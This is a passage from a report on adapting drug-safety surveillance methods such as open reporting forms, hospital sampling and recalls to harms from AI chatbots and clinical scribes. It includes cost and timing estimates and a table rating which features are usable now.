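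A council could review a scribe's mistake in the same way. In the case of the mother whose "dead on my feet" became suicidal thoughts in her file, the trigger was a figure of speech, which the scribe recorded as a statement of risk. The false note then influenced a child protection decision. The council might then have the scribe link every mention of suicide to the recording, so that the social worker can play back the sentence before approving the note.

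Mui and colleagues tried their method on five illustrative cases. In one, an AI tool accepted a pill bottle's instruction to take methotrexate daily instead of weekly, an error that can kill. Two clinicians classified all five cases and agreed on all 20 judgements. Their agreement is limited evidence that the method is reliable, because both clinicians' initials match those of the paper's authors and the cases had already been written up clearly. Real cases with missing logs will be harder to classify. The method excludes patients' own use of consumer chatbots, where the hospital has no tool to fix.

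### Cost and speed

Suppose a chatbot update causes 3,000 extra psychiatric emergencies a year across a country with 5,000 hospitals. If professionals report 6% of them, as with drug reactions, five reports will arrive within about ten days. A sample of 100 hospitals would see about 60 cases a year, so it would take four months to reach the 20 needed for a stable estimate. If the harm affected only 100 people a year, five reports would take ten months to arrive, and the sample would take ten years to reach 20 cases. An open form is therefore better for discovering a harm, especially a rare one, while a sample is better for measuring a common one.

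Receiving reports is cheap. The FDA's seven old databases handled about 6 million reports a year for $37 million, or roughly $6 each, not counting the staff who investigate. If each sampled hospital needed $40,000 a year for part of a coder's time, a hundred hospitals would cost $4 million a year. Case reviews take several professionals an hour or two each, so a hospital can hold them only for serious or puzzling cases. Monitoring by the AI company could be the fastest, finding problems within hours of an update, but it would find only those that show up in conversations and that the company chose to look for.

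The verdicts below apply if no government creates a new regulator for chatbots. "With changes" means the feature needs a new question, rule or data source before it can work for AI.

| Feature | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open form for suspected harm, as in VAERS | Usable now | It can find harms that nobody predicted, but it can't give rates |
| Public list of signals under investigation | Usable now | It gives readers more context than raw counts |
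| Hospital case review | Usable now for workplace tools; unsuitable for private chatbot use | Staff can change their own tool, but not a product the patient chose |
| Batch number | With changes | Companies would have to show a version number and announce every update |
| Doses sold as a measure of exposure | With changes | Companies would have to disclose users and hours of use; nobody can count use of downloaded models |
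| Random sample of hospitals, as in NEISS | With changes | Staff would have to ask about AI; schools could count deepfakes the same way |
| Dashboard for monitoring after sale | With changes for scribes; unsuitable for chatbots in its present form | It relies on an expert who checks the output |
| Public complaints with the maker's reply | With changes | The public version must not identify patients or pupils |
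| Regular reports from makers, as for cars | With changes | This needs a law and audits, and companies seldom learn what happened to a user |
| Device error codes | Unsuitable for bias and gradual decline | These errors appear only when someone compares many cases |
| Recall or forced correction | With changes for models on a company's servers; unsuitable for open-weight copies | Regulators would need the power to order it, and nobody can reach every copy |
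| Notice to the maker | Usable now for chatbots and scribes; unsuitable for altered open-weight models | Hosting sites, app stores and other schools need the warning instead |
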